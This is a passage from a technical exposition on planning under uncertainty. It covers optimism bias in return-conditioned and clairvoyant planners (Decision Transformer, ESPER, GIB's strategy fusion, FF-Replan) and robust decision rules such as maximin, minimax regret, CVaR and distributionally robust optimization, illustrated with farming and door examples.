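max over driving styles i of (min over responses j of Rᵢⱼ)

where Rᵢⱼ is the predicted return of style i when the traffic responds in way j. It carries out the first action and plans again. In the two-action example, this rule compares −10 with 4 and takes the second action. The separation of the two models is what prevents the planner from choosing its own luck. Preparing for the worst response is a further decision, and a planner with separate models and good probabilities could average over the responses instead.

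The team also ran two larger tests in CARLA, a driving simulator. NoCrash involves driving to a destination through dense traffic in a town that was not in the training data. Leaderboard adds lane changes and motorways.

| | Toy: mean return | Toy: runs without a crash | NoCrash: success | Leaderboard: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPLT | 78.5 | 100% | 96.3% | 68.5 |
| Decision Transformer, highest return in the data | 28.5 | 50% | 92.0% | 63.4 |
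| Decision Transformer, hand-tuned target | 73.4 | 100% | 96.0% | 70.4 |
| Trajectory Transformer | 58.8 | 100% | 89.0% | 55.7 |
| Plain imitation of the data | 58.0 | 100% | 95.3% | 51.7 |
| Implicit Q-Learning | – | – | 99.0% | 66.5 |

In the toy driving task, Decision Transformer crashed every time the car in front braked when it was conditioned on the highest return in the data. Trajectory Transformer avoided crashes with its default settings, which keep the search close to likely futures, but it performed no better than plain imitation. With a more aggressive search, its return rose to 67.3 and it crashed in about 8% of runs.

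The larger tests are harder to interpret. On NoCrash, SPLT's lead over plain imitation is one percentage point, which is within the variation between training runs. Implicit Q-Learning, which estimates the values of actions and does no planning, did better than both. On Leaderboard, Decision Transformer with the highest target had slightly fewer collisions per kilometre than SPLT (1.7 against 1.9), though its results varied widely. The hand-tuned version did best, but Villaflor and colleagues found the right target only by trial and error, and doubt that anyone could guess it without knowing the test conditions. The toy problem shows that the bias is real, but the CARLA tests provide much less evidence about how often it matters in ordinary traffic.

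*Scalable Decision-Making in Stochastic Environments through Learned Temporal Abstraction* (Luo, Pettet and colleagues, 2025) compares planners on simulated walking robots. Its planner, L-MAP, averages over the possible results of each action. L-MAP and Trajectory Transformer scored nearly the same on the standard deterministic tasks, 79.7 and 78.9, but on tasks with added randomness L-MAP scored 68.6 and Trajectory Transformer only 46.3. This is what we would expect if optimism were the problem. But the two planners differ in other ways, and a risk-averse method designed for random environments scored only 48.7 on the same tasks, so optimism can't be the only cause of low scores.

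### When it is safe to ask for an outcome

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows that more data would not fix Decision Transformer. In its gambling example, the data come from an agent that chose at random among three actions. The safe action always pays 1. A small bet pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5. A large bet averages −5 and never pays exactly 1.

An operator who knows that 1 is achievable asks for 1. The network then imitates the episodes that ended with 1, and the share of small bets among them is

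(1/3 · 1/2) / (1/3 · 1/2 + 1/3 · 1) = 1/3

So the agent takes the small bet a third of the time and the safe action two thirds of the time. Its average return is 1/3 × (−2.5) + 2/3 × 1, or about −0.17, although the safe action would have returned 1 every time. The episodes it imitates include the small bets that won and none of those that lost. Collecting more data adds more winning bets to these episodes, but still no losing ones.

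The paper also proves exactly when such a request is safe, given unlimited data and a perfect fit. Let z be the requested outcome, xₜ the state at step t and aₜ the action. The agent will achieve z every time if and only if, in the data,

P(xₜ | x₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁) = P(xₜ | x₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁, z)

In words, if someone already knows the actions, learning that the trajectory ended in z must tell them nothing more about how the world responded. A return of 1 doesn't meet this condition, because if the agent took the small bet and ended up with 1, the bet must have won.

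ESPER, the remedy that Paster and colleagues propose, sorts the trajectories into clusters. Its training penalises any clustering that helps a second network predict chance events. ESPER then relabels each trajectory with the average return of its cluster and trains a Decision Transformer on those labels. In the gambling example, the ideal clustering groups trajectories by action, which gives the three actions labels of 1, −2.5 and −5. Requesting a return of 1 then always produces the safe action.

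The table gives the best average result of each method on three tasks, where the maximum is 1.

| | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 (simplified) | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Connect Four opponent has a 20% chance of ignoring the rightmost column, and some of the data come from a player who always plays there, so the data contain many lucky wins. The paper's results table gives Decision Transformer 0.80 on this game, which would beat CQL, but its text says the agent could not get above 0.2, a win rate of 60%. On 2048, a sliding-tile puzzle, increasing the data from 250,000 frames to 5 million did not change Decision Transformer's performance.

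*ACT* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a different label, the advantage, which is how much an action's estimated average return exceeds the average for the situation. Like ESPER's label, the advantage can average over chance events instead of crediting the action for them.

### Later results on imitating success

In 2019, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed upside-down reinforcement learning, a close relative of Decision Transformer. He acknowledged that it finds the best policy only in deterministic environments, and suggested using expected returns in others. Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, show in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (2025) that, under certain conditions, these methods stay close to optimal if the environment is close enough to deterministic. The guarantee doesn't extend to environments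 with more randomness, and in one of the paper's examples a tiny change in the environment's probabilities makes the agent's success rate change abruptly.

In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) studies agents that imitate only successful trajectories. This is a common step in training language models, where developers sample many answers and train on the good ones. Russo proves that exact imitation of success never lowers the success rate, even in a random world, as long as success is what the operator cares about.

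This fits the gambling example. The random agent ends with exactly 1 in half of its episodes, and the agent that imitates those episodes does so 83% of the time. That is an improvement for anyone who wants a 1 and doesn't mind the losses. Russo's theorem guarantees improvement over the data, whereas Paster and colleagues' condition is about reaching the outcome every time.

Russo also gives a way to define success when the operator does care about the average. The method rescales all returns to between 0 and 1, then counts each trajectory as a success with probability equal to its rescaled return. In the two-action example, the returns −10, 4, 6 and 10 become 0, 0.7, 0.8 and 1, so the first action succeeds 50% of the time and the second 75%. Imitating the successes means taking the second action with probability 0.75/(0.5 + 0.75) = 0.6, which raises the average return from 2.5 to 3. Each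 further round multiplies the odds in favour of the second action by 1.5, and after ten rounds its probability is 98%.

Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove that, for a broad class of problems, such repetition leads to the best policy that uses only actions the initial agent sometimes took. This can be slow. In Russo's example of two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, one round raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%.

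The problem returns when the operator sets a high threshold. Russo simulates a choice among 100 options, 99 of which yield 0.5 on average but usually close to 0 or 1. The other reliably yields about 0.9. Raising the threshold helps at first, because the reliable option passes more often than the rest. Beyond a certain point, it rarely passes, the volatile options pass by luck, and the imitator does worse than choosing at random.

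Return conditioning can do well in a random environment if the requested return is realistic. Rawat tested it on a simulated shop that sells 30 perishable items over 20 periods with random demand. Decision Transformer earned 96.3% of the optimal profit, and a simpler return-conditioned network earned 97.0%. The requested return was close to what an optimal policy earns on average, so reaching it didn't require lucky demand. The data also came from a sensible pricing rule, and plain imitation of it earned 96.8%, so conditioning added almost nothing. When the prices in the data were 90% random, the two return-conditioned methods fell to 86%, while CQL stayed near 92%.

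Some newer planners can still make the original error. A diffusion model generates an entire trajectory at once by gradually removing noise from a random start, and a planner can steer this process towards high returns. Banerjee and Schneider (2026), in *Cost-Aware Diffusion Active Search*, tried this for robots that search an area for hidden objects with noisy sensors. When the model generated actions together with the robot's future beliefs about where the objects were, the plans were too optimistic and led to poor exploration. They instead generated only the actions and scored them by expected reward, averaged over possible object locations and sensor readings. *Cross-Domain Energy-Guided Diffusion Generation for Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the older method of generating several trajectories and following the one with the highest predicted return. This does little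 harm if the task is nearly deterministic.

### Control as inference

The same problem arises in control as inference, a framework that treats planning as a question about probabilities. It introduces an imaginary event O, "the agent behaved optimally", which is more likely the higher the return. The planner then asks what the agent probably did, given that O occurred. As *Risk-sensitive control as inference with Rényi divergence* (2024) sets out, with costs in place of rewards, the answer has the form

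P(trajectory | O) ∝ P(trajectory) · exp(β · return)

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and β controls how strongly high returns count. Diffuser, an influential diffusion planner, samples from a distribution of the same form, according to *Fast Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion* (2025).

The formula multiplies the probability of the whole trajectory, including the chance events. Given O, the agent was probably lucky. For a single decision, the probability of an action becomes

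P(a | O) ∝ P(a) · E[exp(β · return) | a]

With β = 1 and both actions equally likely beforehand, the first action in the example gets (e¹⁰ + e⁻¹⁰)/2, or about 11,013, and the second gets (e⁶ + e⁴)/2, or about 229. The planner takes the first action 98% of the time because the exponential grows so fast that the single 10 outweighs everything else. With β below about 0.12, it would take the second action more often.

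Noise in the reward is enough to cause this. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) calculates that a reward drawn from a normal distribution with mean x and variance s multiplies the "probability" of optimality by exp(x + s/2). A reward with mean 0 and variance 4 therefore looks as good as a guaranteed reward of 2.

The usual fix is to hold the world's probabilities at their true values and let only the policy change. The planner then looks for the policy with the best expected return, minus a penalty for moving away from its prior choice of actions. For a single decision the result is

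P(a) · exp(β · E[return | a])

up to a constant. The only change is that the average is now inside the exponential. In the example, the two actions get e⁰ = 1 and e⁵ ≈ 148, and the planner takes the second 99.3% of the time. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) confirms that the restriction matters. In a looser approximation that leaves the world's probabilities free, the planner's beliefs about what happens next tilt towards states of high value.

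### What optimism is good for

Optimism is useful when an agent doesn't know how good an action is and can find out by trying it. If the action turns out well, the agent gains, and if it doesn't, the agent learns this and can stop choosing it. A pessimistic agent that never tries the action may never discover that it was the best one.

R-Max, an algorithm that Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2002, plans as if any action it has not tried often enough in a given state leads to the highest possible reward. Either the plan works or the agent collects data on an action it knew little about. After enough tries, the observed results replace the optimistic assumption.

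Methods based on upper confidence bounds do this more gradually. They choose the action with the highest value of

average return so far + c · √(ln N / n)

where n is the number of times the agent has tried this action, N is the total number of tries, and c sets the size of the bonus. Suppose an agent faces the two-action example 10,000 times without knowing the odds, with c = 10. If the average return of the first action settles near its true value of 0, the agent will take that action only about 30 times.

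This kind of optimism fades as the agent learns, because uncertainty about an average shrinks with more trials. More trials don't reduce the randomness of each outcome, though. The first action can still yield 10 on the ten-thousandth try, so a maximax agent would take it every time. Luo and colleagues' planner relies on this difference. It adds a bonus of this form when deciding which actions to simulate next, but it estimates each action's value by averaging.

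This kind of exploration requires that mistakes be tolerable and that the agent get another try. An agent driving a car can't safely test whether the car in front will brake. An agent that learns only from a fixed set of records, as Decision Transformer originally did, can't test its optimistic guesses at all.

Exploring can lose a lot of profit even when each mistake loses little. Rawat simulated a seller choosing among 100 prices over 200,000 rounds and added up the profit lost compared with always charging the best price. UCB1, the standard upper-confidence method, lost 6,734. A crude rule that charged a random price 10% of the time, and otherwise the best price so far, lost 2,263. In theory UCB1 eventually loses less, because its losses grow more slowly, but 200,000 rounds were not enough. The smallest loss, 780, came from an upper-confidence method that adjusted its bonus to the variance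 of the results and used the fact that a customer who accepts one price would also accept any lower one.

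## Plans that can react to what is learned later

A robot has to fetch a cup that may be on a desk or on the kitchen table. It passes the table on the way to the desk, so it should check there first. *POrTAL* (2025), a paper on robot planning, uses this example to show that a planner that assumes a single outcome will generally send the robot to the desk first and then, if the cup isn't there, all the way back to the kitchen.

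The better plan is a policy in which the robot looks at the table, takes the cup if it is there, and otherwise goes on to the desk. A fixed list of movements can't do this, because the right next step depends on what the robot sees. According to the textbook chapter *Planning with Uncertainty*, an agent that is not omniscient should plan to react to its environment.

Simulation makes it easy to plan these reactions wrongly, because the program has the whole simulated future in memory, including facts that the real agent will learn only later or never. A valid plan must satisfy non-anticipativity, which means each decision may depend only on what the agent will know at that point.

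### Decisions before and after the harvest

The farmer from the earlier example plants before she knows the weather, and buys and sells after the harvest. Gamma-Opt therefore uses one planting area per crop for all three kinds of year, but a separate amount for each purchase and sale in each kind of year. That makes 3 shared decisions and 18 separate ones. Operations researchers call the later decisions recourse.

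A scenario tree shows this order. The farmer's tree starts at a single point, where she plants. Three branches lead from it, one for each kind of year, and she trades at the end of each branch. If she farms for a second year, she plants again at each of those three points, and each splits into three more branches, so the tree ends in nine futures. The first planting must be the same in all nine. She can plan three different second plantings, one for each way the first year might go, but not nine, because she won't yet know the second year's weather when she plants.

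In symbols, if the agent cannot tell futures s and s′ apart at time t, then

xₜ(s) = xₜ(s′)

where xₜ(s) is the decision that the plan makes at time t in future s.

### A planner that always knows the door

Suppose an agent can take a safe action that gives a reward of 6 or a risky action that leads to two closed doors. One door has a reward of +10 behind it and the other has −10. The agent must open one without being able to tell which is which, and each door is equally likely to be the good one. The risky action is therefore worth 0 on average, so the agent should take the safe one.

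A planner simulates 1,000 futures and solves each one separately. In about half of them the +10 is behind the left door, so the best plan is to take the risky action and open the left door. In the others the best plan is to take the risky action and open the right door. The planner gets 10 in every future, so it scores the risky action 10 and recommends it. Its mistake is to open different doors in futures that the real agent can't tell apart, and it makes this mistake even though the model is accurate, the sample is large, and it averages over all the futures.

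With this error, the planner can foresee chance outcomes but not choose them, whereas searching for the best future in effect lets it choose them. The table compares the two errors on the doors and on the earlier coin-flip example, in which the first action yields 10 or −10 and the second yields 6 or 4.

| | Score if the planner chooses its luck | Score if the planner foresees its luck | True average |
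|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip, first action | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flip, second action | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Doors, risky action | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Doors, safe action | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Foresight does no harm in the coin-flip example because the agent has nothing left to decide after it acts, whereas in the doors example it still has to choose a door.

A score based on foresight can be too high but never too low. In any one future, the best plan for that future does at least as well as any policy would. Averaging over all futures gives

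E[max over plans of return] ≥ max over policies of E[return]

*What type of inference is planning?* (2024) derives an inequality of this kind for planners that learn all the chance events in advance. In the doors example, the left side is 10 and the right side is 6.

An overestimate doesn't always lead to a bad choice. If the safe action were worth -1 instead of 6, the planner would be right to choose the risky action, even though it would still overestimate that action's value by 10. In *Understanding the Success of Perfect Information Monte Carlo Sampling*, Long, Sturtevant and colleagues (2010) note that the choice is wrong only if the best later move differs between worlds that the agent can't distinguish and some other action is reliably better than guessing.

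### The expected value of perfect information

Solving each future separately is still a good way to measure how much the uncertainty costs. If the farmer could make the ideal plan for each kind of year, her profit would average $115,406. She can't achieve this average because she would have to match her planting to weather she can't foresee. The best plan she can follow averages $108,390. The difference, $7,016, is the expected value of perfect information.

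This is the most she should pay per year for a perfect forecast before planting. An imperfect forecast can't be worth more. Perfect foresight would add $11,130 to her profit in a low year and $9,250 in an average year, but only $667 in a high year, because her best overall plan is already nearly ideal for high years.

The farmer's problem also shows when it is valid to solve futures separately. Once the planting is fixed, a program can work out the best purchases and sales for each year on its own, and the average will be correct because the farmer will know the harvest before she trades.

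### Paying for information, and waiting

Suppose that, before opening a door, the agent can give up 1 unit of reward to learn which one hides the +10. Taking the risky action and getting this hint is worth 10 − 1 = 9, which is better than the safe 6. The clairvoyant planner also scores this plan at 9, but it scores the risky action without the hint at 10, because it chooses the right door in every simulated future even without the hint. The agent therefore declines the hint, has to guess, and averages 0.

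Even an unreliable hint can be worth buying. If it is right with probability q, following it is worth

10q − 10(1 − q) − 1 = 20q − 11

which is more than 6 when q is above 0.85.

Waiting can be worth its cost for the same reason. Suppose a baker could open a second shop for 100. Next year the council will decide whether to build a railway station nearby, and the chances are even. The shop will be worth 180 with a station and 60 without one. Holding the premises for a year costs 10.

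- Opening now is worth 0.5 × 180 + 0.5 × 60 − 100 = 20.
- Waiting, and opening only if the council approves the station, is worth 0.5 × (180 − 100) − 10 = 30.

The baker should wait, and it would be worth paying up to 20 to do so, because waiting avoids a loss of 40 half the time. But like the farmer's best overall plan, waiting is not the best plan for any single future. The baker does best to open now if there will be a station and never to open if there won't.

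A clairvoyant planner that scores each first action in both futures and averages the scores still gets 30 for waiting. But if the council will not decide for two years and the baker can hold the premises for only one, the baker will know no more after that year than today, so waiting is worth only 20 − 10 = 10. The planner still scores it at 30. This type of planner assigns no value to seeking information, but it treats any delay as if it brought complete information.

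### Strategy fusion in bridge programs

In bridge, the declarer sees two of the four hands and has to guess the other two. Matthew Ginsberg's program GIB, introduced in 1998, deals the unseen cards at random, usually 50 times, in ways that fit the bidding and play so far. It then solves each deal as if every hand were visible and plays the card with the best total score.

In *GIB*, Ginsberg (2001) gives an example with four lines of play. Line A succeeds if West has a certain queen, and line B succeeds if East has it. Line C puts off the guess, and line D succeeds wherever the queen is. GIB correctly gives A and B a 50% chance and D a 100% chance. But it also gives C a 100% chance, because in every simulated deal the queen's location is available when GIB has to guess. So it chooses between C and D at random.

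Ian Frank and David Basin named this error strategy fusion. The program combines a different strategy for each deal into one that no player could follow. They argued in *Search in Games with Incomplete Information* (1996) that sampling possible deals must lead to suboptimal play, however many deals are sampled. They also identified a second error, non-locality, which comes from ignoring what an opponent's earlier moves reveal. For example, if an opponent holding the queen would have won at once and the game is still going on, the opponent doesn't hold the queen, but a search that solves each deal separately will miss this.

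Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig call the approach "averaging over clairvoyancy" in their AI textbook. In an example from the course notes *Stochastic and Partially Observable Games*, one road leads to a pot of gold and the other leads to a fork. One branch of the fork leads to two pots of gold, and on the other branch a bus will run you over.

GIB was nevertheless far better than earlier programs. It solved 100 of the 180 problems in a commercial set, while the rival program Bridge Baron solved 33. It finished twelfth in a card-play contest against 34 of the world's best players at the 1998 world championships. Other competitive bridge programs then adopted similar methods, which *The αμ Search Algorithm for the Game of Bridge* (2019) described as still the state of the art.

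Bridge experiments give some indication of how much strategy fusion hurts play. On a large set of bridge problems, Frank, Basin and Matsubara (1998), in *Finding Optimal Strategies for Imperfect Information Games*, found that sampling deals solved 66%, while a method designed to avoid sampling's errors solved over 95%. The better method also revealed five mistakes in the expert text that supplied the problems. But such problems usually depend on the kind of choice that sampling gets wrong. Ginsberg later gave GIB's declarer play a search for one line of play that works across many deals. Long and colleagues report that this gained only 0.1 international match points per deal. Ginsberg (2000), in *Monte Carlo Methods*, puts the gap between an average club player and a world-class expert at about 2.

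### Replanning on a simplified problem

FF-Replan caused a similar surprise among researchers in automated planning. It removes all the chance from a problem, a step called determinization, and gives the result to FF, a fast planner for problems without chance. It follows FF's plan until something unexpected happens, then makes a new plan from there. *FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes two versions. One keeps only the most likely effect of each action, and it won the 2004 International Probabilistic Planning Competition. The other turns every possible effect into a separate action, so FF can plan as if it could choose which effect occurs.

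Yoon and colleagues also ran the second version on the 2006 competition problems, though it was not an official entry. Averaged over the nine kinds of problem, it reached the goal in 77% of trials, compared with 54% for the official winner. But it was sometimes inefficient. In a ball-catching task, its successful trials took an average of 588 actions, compared with 20 for the winner, although the winner succeeded less than half as often.

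FF-Replan did badly when a mistake could not be undone. In one problem from 2004, a driver can take a route with spare tyres along the way or a route without any, and a flat tyre with no spare ends the trip. Both versions of FF-Replan reached the destination in only 7 of 30 trials, while one competitor did so in all 30. In a travel problem where each attempt at a step is very unlikely to succeed, the version that keeps only the most likely effect never reached the goal, because it ignored the possibility of success. The other version reached it every time, since repeated attempts carried little penalty. Yoon and colleagues concluded that most of the competition problems did not test the real difficulty of planning under uncertainty.

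They suggested moving towards hindsight optimisation, which draws all the chance events at random, plans with full knowledge of them, and repeats this for many draws. FF can then no longer choose a lucky effect, and rare disasters appear in some of the draws. This would help with the flat tyres but not with the two doors, because the planner would still know which door to open.

### When foresight does little harm

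Long and colleagues looked for features of a game that predict whether clairvoyant search will play it well. They generated small artificial games and compared the search with optimal play. The search did worst when a player's last moves could still change who won, because it put off the important decisions until then. It did very well when the game revealed hidden information quickly. A strong bias towards one player also helped, but to a lesser extent.

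They then measured these features in real games. In skat and hearts, two trick-taking games, the last moves rarely change the result and every card played reveals something. They estimated that errors in the last three tricks of skat would lose clairvoyant search about 11 points over a 180-deal tournament, in which chance alone typically moves the score by 778. In Kuhn poker, which has only three cards, players reveal nothing until the end. With optimal play, the second player wins an average of 0.056 bets per game. A second player using clairvoyant search wins as much against an optimal opponent, but loses 0.166 against one that exploits its mistakes.

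Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, measured the same features in Legends of Code and Magic, a card game made for AI competitions, and found them favourable. Rubin's agent beat the competition champion in 51.35% of 10,000 games, but without search it won only 26.8%. Opponents trained to exploit each agent won 90% of their games against the champion, which does not search, and 62% to 69% against two versions of Rubin's agent.

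This is weaker evidence for clairvoyant search than it may seem. Rubin's agent scores each complete plan for its turn against many possible opposing hands and plays the one with the best average score. Because each plan stays the same across all the hands, the agent avoids much of the strategy fusion that affects GIB.

A policy can also be trained on solutions worked out with knowledge of what happens later. *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs* (2022) used this approach to assign requested virtual machines to physical servers. Its best policy saved 4.33 servers compared with a standard packing rule, close to the 4.96 that perfect foresight would have saved. Three ordinary learning methods did slightly worse than the packing rule. According to the paper, the bias from hindsight could have been of any size in this problem, so theory did not guarantee the result. However, *The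 Bayesian Prophet* (2019) proves that for a large class of allocation problems, a simple rule's expected loss compared with perfect foresight does not grow with the number of requests.

### Planning without foresight

The direct remedy is to solve the whole scenario tree at once and require the agent to make the same decision in all futures it can't yet tell apart. This gives the farmer her $108,390 plan. But large trees are hard to solve. With three kinds of year, a ten-year tree has 59,049 futures and 29,524 points at which the farmer must decide what to plant.

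Another method samples futures but organises the search by what the agent will have observed. Without the hint, all the simulated futures that reach the two doors look the same to the agent, so the search keeps one average for "open left" and one for "open right" across all of them. Both averages are near 0. If the agent buys the hint, the futures divide into two groups, and in each group one door averages 10. The search therefore correctly values the hint at 9 after its cost, without any special rule about information. *Re-determinizing Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search in Hanabi* (2019) describes a version for a single agent that keeps a collection of possible worlds and updates it after each real action and observation.

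Some methods remove only part of the foresight, to save computing time. *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning* (2024) delays the point at which the search treats all the cards as visible, which helped most in games where strategy fusion matters most. Yoon and colleagues tried each possible first action in simulation, let FF-Replan choose the later ones, and averaged the results. The simulated FF-Replan has no access to future outcomes, so its mistakes worsen the average result for that first action. This method did significantly better than plain FF-Replan on a block-stacking problem in which blocks can explode.

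Another method lets the planner see the future but penalizes it for using what it sees. In the doors example, the penalty subtracts 10 from the score if the agent opens the door hiding the +10, and adds 10 if it opens the door hiding the −10. For an agent that can't tell the doors apart, the penalty averages zero. A clairvoyant planner always opens the right door and loses 10 every time, so its score for the risky action falls from 10 to 0, the true value.

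According to *Information Relaxation and A Duality-Driven Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Programs* (2020), the idea goes back to 1976, when R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Roger Wets showed how to penalize violations of non-anticipativity. The ideal penalty is hard to find in larger problems, so analysts usually use an approximate one. As long as the penalty averages zero for any policy that doesn't use future information, the clairvoyant score remains an upper limit on what any such policy can achieve. *Lookahead-Bounded Q-Learning* (2020) notes that the average return of any such policy gives a lower limit, so the gap between the two limits is the most that policy could still be improved.

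## Rules for choosing the most robust action

The plan with the highest average profit is the farmer's best choice only if the three kinds of year are equally likely and she cares about nothing but that average. If she doubts the probabilities, or has a loan to repay and worries more about a bad year than about the average, she might want a robust action, one that does acceptably across many scenarios. Decision theorists have defined robustness precisely in several ways, and the resulting rules often lead to different choices.

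The table compares five plans, using the yields and prices from Gamma-Opt. Four are the plans in the earlier profit table. The fifth is a compromise with 150 acres of wheat, 80 of corn and 270 of beets, which earns $51,340 in a low year, $113,050 in an average year and $159,400 in a high year. A plan's regret in a given year is the best possible profit for that year minus the plan's profit.

| Plan | Worst year | Mean of the worst two years | Mean | Best year | Largest regret |
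|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-year plan | 59,950 (best) | 73,275 | 86,600 | 113,250 | 54,417 |
| Average-year plan | 55,120 | 86,860 (best) | 107,240 | 148,000 | 19,667 |
| High-year plan | 47,700 | 77,692 | 107,683 | 167,667 (best) | 12,250 |
| Highest-mean plan | 48,820 | 79,085 | 108,390 (best) | 167,000 | 11,130 |
| Compromise | 51,340 | 82,195 | 107,930 | 159,400 | 8,610 (best) |

Each column has a different winner, so calling one of these plans "the most robust" means nothing until someone names the rule.

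### Worst cases, best cases and regrets

The statistician Abraham Wald built a theory of decisions around maximin in the 1940s. This rule scores each action by its worst outcome and picks the action with the highest score:

max over actions a of (min over scenarios s of U(a, s))

For the farmer, U(a, s) is her profit from plan a in year s. Maximin protects against the worst scenario on the list and needs no probabilities. When the outcomes are costs, the same rule picks the action with the smallest maximum cost and is called minimax. *Nondeterministic vs. Probabilistic Models* compares the rule's assumption to Murphy's Law, that anything that can go wrong will.

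All of the farmer's plans earn least in a low year, so maximin chooses the plan that earns the most in a low year. In other problems, different actions have different worst scenarios, and the maximin choice may not be the best action in any scenario.

Leonid Hurwicz, an economist, proposed in 1951 to take the best outcome into account as well. His rule scores an action by

α · (best outcome) + (1 − α) · (worst outcome)

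where α is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses the decision-maker's optimism. At 0 the rule is maximin, and at 1 it is maximax. It protects against giving up a large possible gain for a slightly better worst case. For the farmer, the low-year plan wins if α is below about 0.12, the average-year plan between 0.12 and 0.25, the highest-mean plan between 0.25 and 0.63, and the high-year plan above that. One drawback is that everything between the two extremes drops out. An action with one terrible outcome and 99 excellent ones gets the same score as an action with 99 terrible outcomes and one excellent one.

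Minimax regret, which Leonard Savage set out in the same year, compares each action with the best alternative in each scenario:

regret(a, s) = (max over actions b of U(b, s)) − U(a, s)

The rule then picks the action whose largest regret is smallest. This protects against finding out afterwards that another choice would have been much better. A scenario that is about equally bad for every action has little influence on the choice, because the regrets in it are small. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes an application of RAND's Robust Decision Making method in which an option is robust if it has low regret across many scenarios.

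In every kind of year, the compromise earns exactly 60% of the highest-mean plan's profit plus 40% of the average-year plan's. Its largest regret is smaller than either plan's because the highest-mean plan has its largest regret in a low year and the average-year plan has its largest in a high one. A search over every way to divide the 500 acres reduces the largest regret slightly further, to about $7,512, with roughly 135 acres of wheat, 100 of corn and 265 of beets.

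### Rules that use uncertain probabilities

Unlike the rules so far, conditional value at risk (CVaR) uses probabilities. It is the average of the worst share λ of outcomes, where the decision-maker chooses λ. With λ = 1/3, the farmer's worst share is the low year alone, so CVaR gives the same ranking as maximin. With λ = 2/3, CVaR is the table's second column, and with λ = 1 it is the ordinary mean. With λ = 1/2, the worst share includes all of the low year and half of the average year, so their weights are 2/3 and 1/3.

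CVaR protects against a group of bad outcomes instead of only the worst one. Of the five plans, the low-year plan has the best CVaR for λ up to about 0.38, the average-year plan from there to 0.94, and the highest-mean plan above that. The average-year plan is therefore best over most of the range, even though it has neither the best worst case nor the highest mean.

Another way to write CVaR is as a worst case over probabilities, as Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, explains in a set of lecture notes. Imagine an opponent who can change the probabilities p₁ to pₖ into q₁ to qₖ, but can't multiply any of them by more than 1/λ. Then

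CVaR(a) = min over q of [q₁ · U(a, s₁) + … + qₖ · U(a, sₖ)], with every qᵢ ≤ pᵢ/λ

With λ = 2/3, the opponent can raise a year's probability from 1/3 to at most 1/2. The opponent does the most harm by giving the two worst years a probability of 1/2 each, so the expected result is again the average of those two years.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a more general rule in 1989, maxmin expected utility. The decision-maker starts with a set of probability distributions, works out each action's expected utility under all of them, and scores the action by the lowest:

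max over a of (min over p in the set of [p₁ · U(a, s₁) + … + pₖ · U(a, sₖ)])

This protects against trusting the wrong probabilities. Suppose one adviser tells the farmer that the three kinds of year are equally likely, and another puts the chance of a low year at 1/2 and the other two at 1/4 each. All five plans have lower expected profits under the second adviser's probabilities, so she compares the plans using those. The average-year plan then has an expected profit of $94,210 and the highest-mean plan $93,498, so she should choose the average-year plan.

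Ranking actions by their worst-case expected utility can explain a pattern of choices that ordinary expected utility can't. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) describes Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment, in which one urn contains 50 red and 50 blue balls and another contains red and blue balls in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. If r is their probability of drawing red from the second urn, r must be below 1/2 for them to prefer the first urn when red wins and above 1/2 for them to prefer it when blue wins, so no single r explains both choices. Someone who assumes the worst r between 0 and 1 for each bet will value either bet on the second urn at 0, and so will prefer the first urn both times.

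Distributionally robust optimization uses the same formula and differs mostly in where the set of distributions comes from, which is usually data. In 1958, Herbert Scarf used this approach to work out how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. As Kuhn and colleagues point out, very different distributions can share a mean and a variance, so a set defined this way includes implausible ones. More recent work starts from a reference distribution, typically the observed frequencies, and includes every distribution within a chosen distance of it.

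The farmer could take equal probabilities as her reference and allow up to ε of the probability to move from one kind of year to another. The most harmful move is from high years to low ones. She should choose the highest-mean plan if ε is below 0.045, the average-year plan if it is between 0.045 and about 0.54, and the low-year plan if it is higher.

Several earlier rules are special cases of this formula. It reduces to expected value when the set contains one distribution, and to maximin when the set contains every possible distribution, because the opponent can then put all the probability on the worst scenario. CVaR falls between the two. Kuhn and colleagues trace the interest in distributional robustness to the complaint that ordinary robust optimization can be too conservative in practice, since it treats every scenario in its set alike and optimizes only for the worst.

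### The price of caution

The low-year plan acts as insurance against a bad harvest. It earns $11,130 more than the highest-mean plan in a low year, but $22,750 less in an average year and $53,750 less in a high year. Averaged equally over the three kinds of year, it earns $21,790 less. If average and high years are equally likely, the low-year plan raises her expected profit only when the chance of a low year is above 77%.

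The average-year plan improves the low year by $6,300 compared with the highest-mean plan and costs only $1,150 on average. Switching from the average-year plan to the low-year plan improves the low year by another $4,830 but costs $20,640 on average. A farmer who looks only at the worst case won't see how much more the second improvement costs than the first.

The low-year plan could still be worth choosing. If the farmer will lose the farm unless she earns at least $58,000, only that plan saves it in a low year. If she needs $50,000, the compromise and the average-year plan both earn enough, and the low-year plan is a waste of money. Profit in dollars is a poor measure of utility in these cases, because the dollar that prevents foreclosure matters far more than the others. If she includes the loss of the farm in her utilities and maximises expected utility, she may well choose the same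 cautious plan, and she can justify it by the risk of losing the farm.

### Robust planning over many steps

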